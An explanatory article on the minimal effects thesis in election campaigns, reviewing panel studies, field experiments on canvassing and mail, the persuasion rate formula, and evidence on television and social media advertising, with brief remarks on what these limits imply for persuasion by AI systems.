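# Minimal Effects of Political Campaigns and the Limits of Mass Persuasion

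## What does it mean to say that campaigns have minimal effects?

The minimal effects thesis is the claim, in political science and communication research, that election campaigns change very few people's votes. It concerns campaigns' efforts to reach voters directly through door-to-door canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising, not the effects of a candidate's record, platform or press coverage. The thesis became the standard view around 1960, had lost most of its defenders by the end of the century, and returned in the 2010s in a narrower form with better evidence. The newer version covers only general elections, in which nominees of rival parties compete and the ballot usually shows each candidate's party.

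### From Erie County to the field experiments

Many writers of the 1920s feared that mass persuasion had large effects. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount in *Persuasion* (2009), their survey of the evidence, that the journalist Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet ran an early large test of that fear during the US presidential election of 1940. They chose Erie County, Ohio, which had about 43,000 people and had voted close to the national result all century, and interviewed a panel of the same 600 residents seven times between May and November. To check whether the interviews themselves changed minds, they also questioned three matched groups of 600 once each, and found few differences. Lowery and De Fleur give the main results in *Milestones in Mass Communication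 Research*. About half of the voters had made up their minds by May, before either party had nominated anyone. The campaign "activated" roughly 14 percent, meaning that undecided people settled on the party their background predicted. About 8 percent switched sides. An index built from social and economic status, religion, and town or country residence predicted the vote fairly well. Of the people it classed as strongly Republican, 74 percent voted Republican, and of those it classed as strongly Democratic, 83 percent voted Democratic.

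Joseph Klapper, a researcher at Columbia University, turned this and similar work into a general doctrine. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, reported that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County and nine times as common in a later panel study of the 1948 election in Elmira. He argued that this happens because people seek out messages they already agree with, remember them selectively, and belong to like-minded groups that discourage them from changing their opinions. His 1960 book, which became the standard statement of the thesis, concluded that attempts at mass persuasion strengthen existing views more often than they change them. He still thought the media could change opinions where those habits and groups were absent or themselves pushed towards change. Klapper (1963) complained that yes-or-no questions about media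 power had held his field back.

The panel studies lacked a comparison group. Everyone in Erie County lived through the campaign, so however many people Lazarsfeld's team interviewed, it could not compare them with voters who had no campaign. Klapper's ten-to-one ratio includes "constancy of opinion" as reinforcement, but a voter whom the campaign held in place looks the same as one who ignored it. Critics also argued that two strong campaigns might each move many voters and cancel out in the total.

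In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, Druckman (2022) argues that Klapper's book discouraged research on persuasion for a generation, but by the mid-1990s political scientists were again studying how mass communication affects opinion. Reviewers of the new work mostly rejected the old thesis, and one wrote in 2015 that it "has not survived". But much of their evidence had weaknesses of its own. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) object that most of it came from observational studies (comparisons of people who happened to see more or less of a campaign), from primaries, or from surveys taken long before election day. They also allow that voters may have been easier to persuade when the two parties' supporters disliked each other less, so some of the older findings of persuasion may have been right for their time.

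Field experiments, which are randomised tests on real voters in real campaigns, revived the thesis. In an early example from 1924, Harold Gosnell sent cards about voter registration to 3,000 people in Chicago and none to another 2,700, and 42 percent of the first group registered against 33 percent of the second. The method became common only after Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran a large turnout experiment in New Haven in 1998. Kalla and Broockman later pooled 49 field experiments on persuasion, nine of them their own, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect in general elections was zero. Randomly assigning individuals also answers the objection that rival campaigns cancel each other out, because a rival campaign does not know who is in which group and cannot aim its reply at one of them.

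### How a field experiment measures persuasion

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether a doorstep conversation wins votes for its candidate, Ortiz. It recruits 10,000 voters into what looks like a general opinion survey. A computer then randomly assigns 5,000 of them to hear a pitch for Ortiz and the other 5,000 to have a placebo conversation about recycling. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how many Ortiz advertisements they see on television.

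Canvassers knock on all 10,000 doors and four in ten voters answer, so 2,000 people hear the pitch about Ortiz and 2,000 hear the placebo, a message about recycling. People who answer the door differ from people who don't (they may be older, or more patient with strangers). A researcher who compared the 2,000 who heard the pitch with an entire control group that no one canvassed would mistake those differences for persuasion. Comparing them with the 2,000 who heard about recycling avoids this mistake, because those people would also have listened to the pitch.

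A week later, researchers survey all 4,000 people again, still with no visible link to the canvass, and ask how they would vote. Suppose 52 percent of the Ortiz group and 50 percent of the placebo group choose Ortiz. The effect among those reached is then two percentage points of vote share. Averaged over all the voters the campaign tried to contact, the effect is only 0.8 points, because six in ten of them were never reached.

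With 2,000 people on each side, chance alone often produces a difference of a point or two, so the gap may not reflect a real effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about −1.1 to +5.1 points. The pitch may have lost Ortiz a few votes, or it may have won her enough to decide most close races. Narrowing the range to one point either way would take about 19,000 listeners in each group, which means knocking on some 96,000 doors. Few campaigns can afford that, so researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. Because small studies leave such a wide range of possible effects, "no significant effect" in one of them is poor evidence that the effect is zero.

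Without the placebo, the researcher would have to compare all 5,000 people in one group with all 5,000 in the other, then scale up the result to account for unanswered doors. This would widen the margin of error from 3.1 points to 4.9 and require 10,000 follow-up interviews instead of 4,000. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) argued in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* that the usual designs were often prohibitively expensive and open to bias, and that combining several such cost-saving methods changes this. Kalla and Broockman used the placebo design in their own canvassing experiments. They also adjusted for voters' answers to the first survey, which narrows the interval further. They checked whether one group dropped out of the later surveys more than the other, because a pitch that annoyed opponents into ignoring the follow-up would otherwise look like a success.

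### Why a shift on a scale is not a shift in votes

Much persuasion research does not measure votes. In a survey experiment, recruited respondents read or watch a message and then answer questions, usually right away and often on a scale from 0 to 100. A gain of five points on that scale cannot be read as five percentage points of vote share, because the two measures have no fixed relation.

Suppose 100 voters rate a candidate, Ortiz, from 0 to 100 and vote for her if their rating is above 50. If a message raises every rating by five points, only voters who started between 46 and 50 change their vote. Ortiz gains eight percentage points if eight voters started in that range, but none if everyone started near 10 or 90. A smaller average shift can also change a vote. If one voter goes from 0 to 100 and the others don't move, the average rises by only one point, but Ortiz gains a vote. When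 voters are rating an issue, such as the minimum wage, a change in opinion must also affect their choice of candidate before it changes their vote.

Researchers sometimes convert between units, but this requires an assumption. Kalla and Broockman measured their canvassing effects in standard deviations on an index that combined vote choice with ratings of the candidates. In an evenly split race, a vote coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so one percentage point equals 0.02 standard deviations. They therefore halved their estimates to convert them to percentage points. This conversion is exact for a question about vote choice alone in a tied race, but only approximate for their index.

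### The persuasion rate

Two points of vote share may be a poor return or an impressive one, depending on how many people heard the message and how many were left to convince. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed a measure in 2007 that corrects for both. The persuasion rate is the share of people reached, and not already in agreement, whom a message converts. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it:

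f = 100 × (yT − yC) / ((eT − eC) × (1 − y0))

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all. The formula assumes that the people in each group who do what the persuader wants are those who would have done it anyway, plus a fraction f of those who received the message and would not otherwise have done it. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula.

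Among the people who answered the door in the Ortiz experiment, all of the treatment group and none of the placebo group heard the pitch, and half would have voted for her anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 100 × 0.02 / (1 × 0.5), or 4 percent. The correction can be far larger. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the treatment group received it and 80 percent would have voted regardless, the rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

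The persuasion rate is easy to overinterpret. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in the published version of *Persuasion*, caution that it varies with the message, the sender and the audience's prior beliefs. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) includes a proof that the commonly used measure does not, in general, give the true rate of persuasion for any group of people. One difficulty is that the simple account above leaves out voters whom a message drives away. If a message wins over six people and loses two, the formula counts four. Econometricians have since worked on better-defined versions, including Jun and Lee (2024) in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*. The original measure remains useful for comparing studies with very different exposure, as long as it is not treated as a forecast.

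### Persuading, mobilising, and the whole campaign

A campaign can gain votes without changing anyone's mind by getting its existing supporters to the polls. The evidence for this effect, called mobilisation, is much stronger than the evidence for persuasion. In Gerber and Green's New Haven experiment, canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, although canvassers reached only about 27 percent of the households they tried. This gives a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent. The term is slightly misleading here because economists apply it to any behaviour. In this case it measures the effect on turnout and doesn't show whether anyone changed sides.

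Persuading an opponent's voter to switch moves the margin by two votes, while turning out a supporter who would have stayed at home moves it by one. Persuasion would therefore gain more votes if the two were equally easy. Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation raised turnout by nearly two percentage points in North Carolina in 2016, but its randomised persuasion canvasses showed no average effect in the last two months of the same campaign. Kalla and Broockman estimate that the turnout canvassers would have produced fewer net votes if they had spent their time on persuasion.

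Nearly all these experiments measure the effect of one additional contact. Voters in the placebo group still watch the debates, see the advertisements and argue with their relatives, so the comparison is between a campaign and the same campaign plus one visit. The extra visit could have a tiny effect even if the whole campaign has a sizeable one. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small for any experiment to detect might add up to enough to decide some elections. They also tested whether the visits failed because voters had already had so much contact that more made no difference. Most voters in the places they studied had received no other persuasive visit at the door, and the visit still did not work. This is fair evidence against that explanation for canvassing, but it is weaker for television, where few people have had no previous exposure. A direct test would randomly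 assign entire campaign strategies to districts, which parties are reluctant to do.

### Three possible limits

Campaign effects may be small for at least three reasons, each with different implications for persuasion by artificial intelligence. First, voters in a general election may already have a party, have heard the arguments and have made up their minds. In that case, a better message would not raise the limit on persuasion, whether it came from a canvasser or an AI system. Second, the messages may be weak. Druckman points out that scholars tend to blame a closed-minded audience when persuasion fails, although the message may not have been compelling, and Kalla and Broockman leave open that campaigns could find more persuasive messages. If so, the experiments show only what human writers and canvassers have achieved so far, and superhuman persuasion remains possible. Third, the messages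 may not reach the people who could be persuaded. Even in the last twelve days of the 1940 campaign, only about half of the Erie County panel had heard a political talk on the radio, and the people who paid most attention were largely those who had already decided. If reach is the constraint, a more persuasive AI system would gain little unless undecided people spent time with it.

The persuasion rate helps to show why the campaign evidence alone cannot settle the matter. The formula can be rearranged to give the change in votes as the share of people reached, times the share not yet in agreement, times the rate at which the message converts them. For Ortiz that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.8 percentage points. Doubling either the reach or the conversion rate would double the result. But the 4 percent conversion rate reflects both the quality of the pitch and the stubbornness of the people who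 heard it, and no experiment with a single pitch can separate the two. Separating them requires testing a much better persuader on the same kind of audience.

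## How many votes do canvassing, phone calls and mail change?

Kalla and Broockman's best guess from earlier studies is that a campaign contacting 800 voters near the end of an American general election changes about one vote. The average effect in the large canvassing experiments they added in 2015 and 2016 was also close to zero. The main evidence against their conclusion comes from France, where canvassing for the Socialist candidate in 2012 appears to have raised his vote share by about three percentage points.

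### Pooling forty earlier studies

Kalla and Broockman began their search for earlier studies with a list from their paper on experimental design. They circulated it on several mailing lists and asked most of the studies' authors whether anything was missing. They accepted randomised trials and some studies that approximate them, such as those in which an accident exposed only some voters to a campaign. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television or online advertisements.

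The original studies reported their results in different forms, so Kalla and Broockman converted them all to percentage points of vote share. If a study measured the gap between two candidates, they halved its estimate, because one switched vote changes the gap by two. If a study's emphasized result was for a subgroup not specified in advance, they used the average for everyone. Where they could, they also calculated the effect among the people reached. In a 2008 experiment in Wisconsin, for example, support for the campaign's candidate was 1.9 points lower among voters whom canvassers tried to visit. Canvassers reached about one in five of them, so the estimated effect among those reached is −9.4 points. This scaling also multiplies the margin of error by about five, so the interval runs from −19.8 to +1.0.

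Kalla and Broockman's main estimate pools 29 results on contact within two months of a general election. The average effect is 0.13 percentage points, or roughly one vote gained for every 800 people contacted. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.55 points, or from a loss of about one vote per 350 people contacted to a gain of about one per 175. They call the upper end the most optimistic estimate that the literature could support.

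Only two of the 29 results were statistically significant, and the results varied about as much as they would by chance alone. Inaccurate survey answers don't explain the average of zero, because the experiments that used official counts from randomly assigned precincts averaged −0.02 points. Selective publication would, if anything, make the average too high. While collecting studies, Kalla and Broockman heard of at least five more experiments that found no effect and that nobody had written up.

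The 0.13-point average depends heavily on one study. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results, and one mail experiment by the political scientist Alan Gerber supplies about 70 percent of the total weight. Gerber randomly assigned whole wards in a US House race in which the incumbent faced a weak challenger who did not actively campaign. Pooling the other 28 results in the same way gives an average of about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. That is one voter in 230 instead of one in 800. The effect is still small and compatible with zero, but the upper limit is twice as high.

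### Nine new studies with one organisation

Canvassing raises turnout more than mail or phone calls do, so it seemed the method most likely to persuade voters, but the earlier evidence was poor. The average effect in the eight existing studies of personal contact close to an election was −2 points, with an interval from about −5.3 to +1.3. Kalla and Broockman therefore served as unpaid consultants on nine studies of campaigns by Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Seven of the studies were randomised experiments.

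The experiments followed the placebo design. Working America chose the voters it wanted to persuade and invited them by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural topics. Its canvassers then visited those who enrolled, using either a persuasive script or a placebo script. The two scripts were identical until the canvasser had identified the voter. In the persuasive script, the canvasser asked which issue was most urgent for the voter's family and which candidate the voter preferred, described Working America as an independent organisation that judged candidates on their records, and explained the candidates' records on the issue the voter had named. Working America offered gift cards to voters who answered the follow-up surveys.

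This was a fairly strong pitch by campaign standards, since canvassers delivered it face to face and tailored it to each voter's concerns. Four of the randomised experiments measured its effect in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. In Florida, the estimate for Democratic candidates was −2.5 points. In North Carolina it was −1.3 for president and 2.2 for the Senate, in Ohio almost exactly zero for both offices, and in Missouri 1.3 for governor. None of these estimates differs significantly from zero. Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate is −0.005 standard deviations on their index of support for the candidate, or about −0.25 percentage points, with an interval from about −2.2 to 1.7.

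They then combined the new studies with the earlier ones, separating personal contact from impersonal contact such as mail and advertising.

| Contact within two months of a general election | Effect (percentage points of vote share) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All methods, earlier studies only | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Canvassing and phone calls, earlier and new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
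| Mail, leaflets and advertising | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| New randomised canvassing experiments, converted | −0.25 | −2.2 to 1.7 |

The estimate of 0.58 points for personal contact is probably too high. In North Carolina, canvassers also handed out flyers about the governor's race without discussing the race. Kalla and Broockman write that they left the flyers out of the average because this wasn't face-to-face persuasion. But their list of pooled results includes two estimates for the flyers, 3.5 and 3.7 points, and the average is 0.58 only if both are included. Without them, it is about 0.1, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.3.

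### Could something else explain the zero?

Weak canvassing is unlikely to explain why Working America found no effect, because its other results were strong. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week after the visit, which is nearly three times the average in other primary experiments. Its turnout canvass in North Carolina was 43 percent more effective than past experiments would predict.

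Everyone in the canvassing comparison had spoken to a canvasser in person. The results therefore can't be explained by inattention to politics, which keeps some voters from ever taking in an advertisement or a mailing.

Saturation with earlier contact is harder to rule out. Kalla and Broockman's evidence that most voters had received no other persuasive visit comes from an election day survey of 5,446 people. Of these, 93 percent recalled television advertising from the campaigns, 54 percent recalled mail and 26 percent recalled contact in person. But only 38 percent of the 718 respondents whom Working America's canvassers had reached recalled any contact in person, so many of those who recalled no visit may have had one. A better argument against saturation is that campaign contact does change votes in hard-fought primaries and ballot measures, although voters in those contests have no party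 label to guide them.

Random assignment already rules out another common explanation, that replies from the rival campaign cancelled the effect.

Even if the average effect is zero, visits could have large effects on particular kinds of voter. Kalla and Broockman checked whether visits moved each party's supporters back towards their own party and found no consistent evidence that they did. They found no clear effect among independents either, but they had little data on them. The estimate for people who lean towards neither party is 4.3 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 14.0, so independents could still be far easier to persuade than everyone else.

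Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, by the last weeks of a campaign, the media have exposed voters to the available arguments, and voters have kept the ones they care about. Most voters also agree with their party on the issues they have opinions about, so more information gives them little reason to leave it. If this is right, a campaign should still be able to persuade people who don't know that they disagree with their party's candidate on something important.

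### Voters who did change their minds

In 2008, an organisation that supported abortion rights found such voters in Oregon, where it was campaigning against the Republican senator. It surveyed voters and kept only those who shared its position, many of whom did not realise that the senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The political scientists Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with the organisation to test three pieces of mail and a phone call that corrected the mistake. Kalla and Broockman calculate from Rogers and Nickerson's data that 64.4 percent of the people contacted supported the Democratic challenger, Jeff Merkley, compared with 60.5 percent of the control group.

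The difference of 3.9 points has an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. It implies a persuasion rate of about 10 percent, because 39.5 percent of the control group did not support Merkley and 3.9 is about a tenth of that. It is one of the two significant results among the 29, and without it the pooled average would fall from 0.13 to about 0.04. The mailing could not have shifted the statewide result by 3.3 points, Merkley's margin of victory, because it went only to supporters of abortion rights who had answered the first survey. Most voters don't answer such surveys.

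Working America looked for persuadable voters by running experiments during the campaign. The North Carolina flyers attacked the Republican governor over HB 2, a law that barred transgender people from bathrooms matching their gender identity. Black voters appeared to move towards the Democratic candidate and white voters away from him. The organisation had not expected this and removed many white voters from its lists. In Ohio, it redirected its canvassers towards the voters who had seemed most persuadable in an earlier experiment. The new targeting appears to have gained 2.75 points in the presidential race among those reached, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2.

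In a brief for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state's presidential race, such targeting won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. If the state is Ohio, this figure probably measures the change in the margin, which is twice the change in vote share.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than that from the randomised experiments. Kalla and Broockman estimated them using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in opinion among people canvassers reached with the change among people they did not reach. The method assumes that opinion in both groups would have changed in the same way without the visits. Of the four estimates for the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina, only one is significant. Their average is 0.9 points, with an interval from about −1.2 to 3.0. Kalla and Broockman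 warn that the exceptions may be flukes.

Candidates may persuade voters better than volunteers do. The economists Jared Barton, Marco Castillo and Ragan Petrie studied a county commission candidate who canvassed in person. A visit raised support by 20.7 percentage points. This was the other significant result among the 29, but its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 41.1. Kalla and Broockman mention later studies in Britain and Italy suggesting smaller effects. Even a large effect would matter mainly in local races, because one person can visit only so many voters. At 45 contacts a day, a candidate would meet about 3,000 people in ten weeks.

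Most of the other positive results in general elections come from contact many months before the vote, and those effects tend to fade. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson 2025) describes an unusually large example from Barack Obama's re-election campaign. In January and February 2012, volunteers tried 345,481 phone numbers in 19 states and completed 54,649 calls. They used talking points about economic security for the middle class, but skipped them if the voter was already certain. A few days later, interviewers who didn't know about the experiment surveyed the treatment and control groups. Among respondents who named a candidate, a completed call raised Obama's share by 5.3 points, with a confidence interval from about 1.2 to 9.4. With undecided respondents included, the increase was 3.5 points, just short of statistical significance. A survey at least twelve weeks after the calls found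 no effect.

Nickerson concedes that an experiment held during the Republican primaries "cannot really answer the critics" who doubt that campaigns persuade anyone. But the experiment is evidence against one explanation for why campaigns fail, which is that volunteers' politics are too far from the average voter's to win anyone over. It also suggests that poor scripts are not the whole problem. An ordinary script changed presidential preferences in February, so if similar scripts fail in October, the audience or its situation has probably changed.

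### The French exception

The largest experiment outside the United States found a much bigger effect close to an election. *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (Pons 2018) tested the canvassing for François Hollande, the Socialist candidate in the 2012 French presidential election. About 80,000 volunteers knocked on five million doors between February and May. The campaign was so large that Pons could randomly assign whole precincts and measure the result in official vote counts instead of survey answers.

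*The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary of the study by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, reports that canvassing raised Hollande's vote share by 3.24 percentage points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. It had no effect on turnout, although canvassers were told to concentrate on left-wing voters who might stay at home. The first-round gain came from right-wing candidates, mainly the incumbent, Nicolas Sarkozy. Canvassing also produced smaller gains for the Socialists in the parliamentary election a month later and in the 2014 European election.

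Pons estimates that canvassing accounted for a quarter of Hollande's winning margin. The Journalist's Resource quotes him explaining that he multiplied the effect by the fraction of French doors that volunteers had knocked on. Hollande won the second round with 51.6 percent of the vote, a margin of 3.2 points, and a quarter of that is 0.8 points. If Hollande gains 2.75 points, Sarkozy loses 2.75, so the margin changes by 5.5. Volunteers must therefore have knocked on roughly 15 percent of doors. Since some of those doors never opened, the effect on people who talked to a canvasser was presumably larger than 2.75 points.

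The result has a serious weakness. The researchers divided France into 3,260 territories and drew up a random list of precincts to canvass in each, but local canvassers followed the list in only 791 of them, and the estimates come from those 791. Across all 3,260, J-PAL reports no significant effect on any outcome. The finding could still be right, because an effect of three points in a quarter of the territories would average less than one point overall and be harder to detect. But leaving out the other territories is valid only if local organisers' willingness to follow the list had nothing to do with which precincts were on it. If they followed it more often when it sent them to places they already thought promising, the canvassed precincts in the 791 territories would have been more favourable to Hollande from the start, and the estimate would be too high.

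If the French effect is real, Kalla and Broockman's explanation cannot hold for every general election. French voters knew which party each candidate belonged to, and many of the visits took place within two months of the vote. One likely difference is that canvassing was less familiar in France. Pons told the American Economic Association that French voters were surprised to find a canvasser at the door, whereas Americans were used to it and often tried to end the conversation quickly. French law also requires radio and television to cover the candidates equally, so a visit may have stood out more than it would in an American swing state. Canvassing has since become common in France, so repeating the experiment could show whether the effect has shrunk as voters have got used to it.

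### What the intervals still allow

The American studies rule out an average effect as large as the French one. Even with the flyers included, the upper end of the interval for personal contact is 1.66 points. In an evenly divided electorate, that would be a persuasion rate of 3.3 percent, or one in 30 of the people reached who did not already support the candidate. The lower end is a loss of one vote for every 200 people reached.

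Estimates for individual races are much less certain. The estimate for canvassing in Ohio's Senate race is almost exactly zero, but its interval runs from −5.9 to 5.7 points, so the visits could have worked very well or backfired. Only the pooled studies show that effects of that size are not typical.

Small positive effects also remain possible, since every pooled interval in the table includes an effect of half a point. That would mean one changed vote for every 200 people reached. At that rate, a campaign that reached a fifth of the electorate once would raise its candidate's overall share by 0.1 points.

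The intervals measure chance error within the campaigns that researchers studied. Researchers ran most of these studies with Democratic or liberal organisations, and nearly all tested messages that campaigns were already using. Kalla and Broockman hope that campaigns could find better messages, and they cite a precedent from research on turnout. Political scientists once thought that some kinds of contact did little to get people to vote, until experiments that drew on psychological theory produced much larger effects from the same kinds.

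## How many votes does advertising change?

Advertising reaches far more people than canvassers can, but each advertisement changes very few votes in an American presidential election. The best evidence from real elections suggests that a candidate gains about a quarter of a percentage point of vote share when the average citizen sees 22 more television advertisements for that candidate. Advertisements have larger effects in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates. The largest experiments on social media advertising found no clear effect, although none measured votes precisely enough to rule out a modest one.

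### Testing single advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated a survey experiment in 29 weeks between March 2016 and that year's presidential election. Each time, the polling company YouGov supplied a nationally representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers picked advertisements that campaigns were spending heavily on or that were in the news. They randomly assigned respondents to watch one or sometimes two of these, or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Respondents then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote in November. In total, 34,000 people took part, and the researchers tested 49 advertisements in 59 comparisons.

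The average advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.09), equivalent to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.1, so the effect on votes could be zero.

Coppock and his colleagues found little sign that the average effect was small because advertisements worked well on some people and backfired on others. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and outside groups' advertisements worked about as well as the candidates' own. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans, and people in battleground states responded much like everyone else.

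Two results were partial exceptions. Among Democrats, pro-Democratic advertisements moved vote choice by 2.7 points in the intended direction, while pro-Republican ones had no significant effect. This looks like the reinforcement that Klapper described, but Republicans showed no such pattern. In one of four tests, the effect on vote choice also appeared to shrink by about 0.9 points a month as the election approached, which would fit Kalla and Broockman's finding that early contact persuades more than late contact.

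The series also shows how misleading single experiments can be. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on favourability, readers would have seen a large backfire in May, and a large success and two smaller backfires in October. They might have invented theories to explain differences that could be due to chance.

It is less certain for votes than for ratings that advertisements all have similar effects. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on vote choice have a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average would gain 2.7 points. But this estimate is imprecise, and they could not rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well.

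### Television advertising in real elections

Campaigns buy more advertising where they expect a close race or a good result, so simply comparing places with many and few advertisements would be misleading. Two studies avoid this problem by using the borders of television markets. Each American county belongs to a market, and campaigns usually buy advertising for a whole market at a time, so two neighbouring counties in the same state can see very different amounts of advertising if a market border runs between them. A border county usually holds only a small part of its market's population, so its politics should have little influence on what campaigns buy.

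*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) applied this method to the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using viewing data to estimate how many advertisements people saw. When the average citizen saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the margin moved about 0.5 percentage points in that candidate's favor, which is a gain of about 0.25 points in vote share.

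Advertising in the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign affected an estimated 2.2 million voting decisions, at a cost of about $170 each. Most of these effects cancelled out because both sides advertised. The average citizen saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by a little over half a million votes, far too few to change the result.

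John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and a co-author extended the method to lower offices. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* quotes their conclusion that television advertising still persuades some voters, especially in races below the presidency. They studied more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, counting how many more advertisements one party broadcast than the other in the last two months. In a simple comparison of counties, a 100-broadcast advantage went with a gain of 0.16 percentage points for a presidential candidate. The gain was only 0.02 points when they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a market border.

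| Office | Gain in vote share from an advantage of 100 broadcasts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

The ranges cover two versions of the analysis, one using all counties and one using only border counties.

The most likely reason for the pattern is that voters know less about candidates for lower offices. In national surveys, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but between 20 and 40 percent could not rate the candidates for the House or Senate. Advertising also reduced "don't know" answers more in House and Senate races than in presidential ones. House and Senate candidates have party labels too, so party labels alone cannot explain why presidential advertising does so little. How much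 voters have already heard about presidential candidates seems to matter more.

Advertising has modest total effects even in races below the presidency. Moving from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage (from three standard deviations below the average to three above) changed the vote share by about 0.5 percentage points for president, 1.35 for governor and 1.6 for attorney general.

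Neither study is an experiment, so both assume that neighbouring counties would have shifted in the same way if they had seen the same advertising. The evidence for this is fairly good. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that the characteristics of border counties did not predict differences in advertising. Sides and Vavreck's team found that future advertising generally did not predict current results, as it would if campaigns were targeting places already shifting towards them.

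### Changing minds or changing who votes

An advertisement can gain votes by winning people over, by getting supporters to the polls or by discouraging opponents from voting. Spenkuch and Toniatti conclude that turnout explains much of the effect in presidential races. Advertising had almost no effect on total turnout, but it seemed to change which party's supporters voted. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered voters living near a market border and found that ten more Democratic advertisements per person raised Democrats' turnout relative to Republicans' by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, with a middle estimate of 0.8.

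Suppose each party's supporters make up a third of the population and 85 percent of those who vote choose their own party's candidate. A change of 0.8 points in relative turnout then moves the margin by 0.33 × (0.85 − 0.15) × 0.8, or about 0.18 points. The measured effect of ten advertisements on the margin was 0.165 points, so turnout could explain all of it. Turnout would explain a little over half of the effect if the lowest turnout estimate is used.

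Sides and Vavreck's team reached the opposite conclusion. A Democrat who votes because of a presidential advertisement will probably also vote for the Democratic candidate for treasurer. If advertising worked mainly through turnout, its effects should be similar for every office, and advertisements for one race should help the party's other candidates. Instead, the effect was up to 19 times larger for lower offices than for president, and the border counties showed no consistent spillover between races. This is strong evidence that advertising for lower offices changes minds. The evidence is weaker for presidential advertising, because a spillover as small as the presidential effect would be very hard to detect.

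*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the effect of digital advertising on turnout. It studied an $8.9 million campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit. For eight months before the 2020 presidential election, Acronym advertised against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden on social media in five battleground states. It targeted voters it considered persuadable and withheld its advertisements from a random control group. The researchers then checked official turnout records for 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group.

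The average person whom Acronym could match to an account received 754 advertisements, counting repeats, far more than in most field experiments. Even so, the average effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points is barely significant, with an interval from about 0 to 1.4. The records do not show how anyone voted, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether Acronym also persuaded people to switch.

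Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. But when they reanalysed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups that respond differently, they found a larger, statistically significant average effect on turnout. The finding of no average effect therefore depends partly on the method.

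Acronym's results make Spenkuch and Toniatti's turnout estimate look surprisingly high. Facebook could match only 60 percent of the treatment group to accounts, so the 0.7-point difference implies an effect of about 1.2 points among the people reached. Divided by 754 advertisements, that is about one-fiftieth of the per-advertisement effect that Spenkuch and Toniatti found for television. Television may well be more powerful than a post in a feed, and registered partisans may respond more than the moderate voters Acronym chose, but these differences seem very unlikely to explain a factor of 50.

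Some observational studies report larger effects on turnout. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, describes research on undisclosed advertisements that discouraged people from voting in 2016. People who saw the ads were less likely to vote. But the advertisers aimed heavily at particular demographic groups, which may have differed in turnout for other reasons.

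### Removing political advertisements from social media

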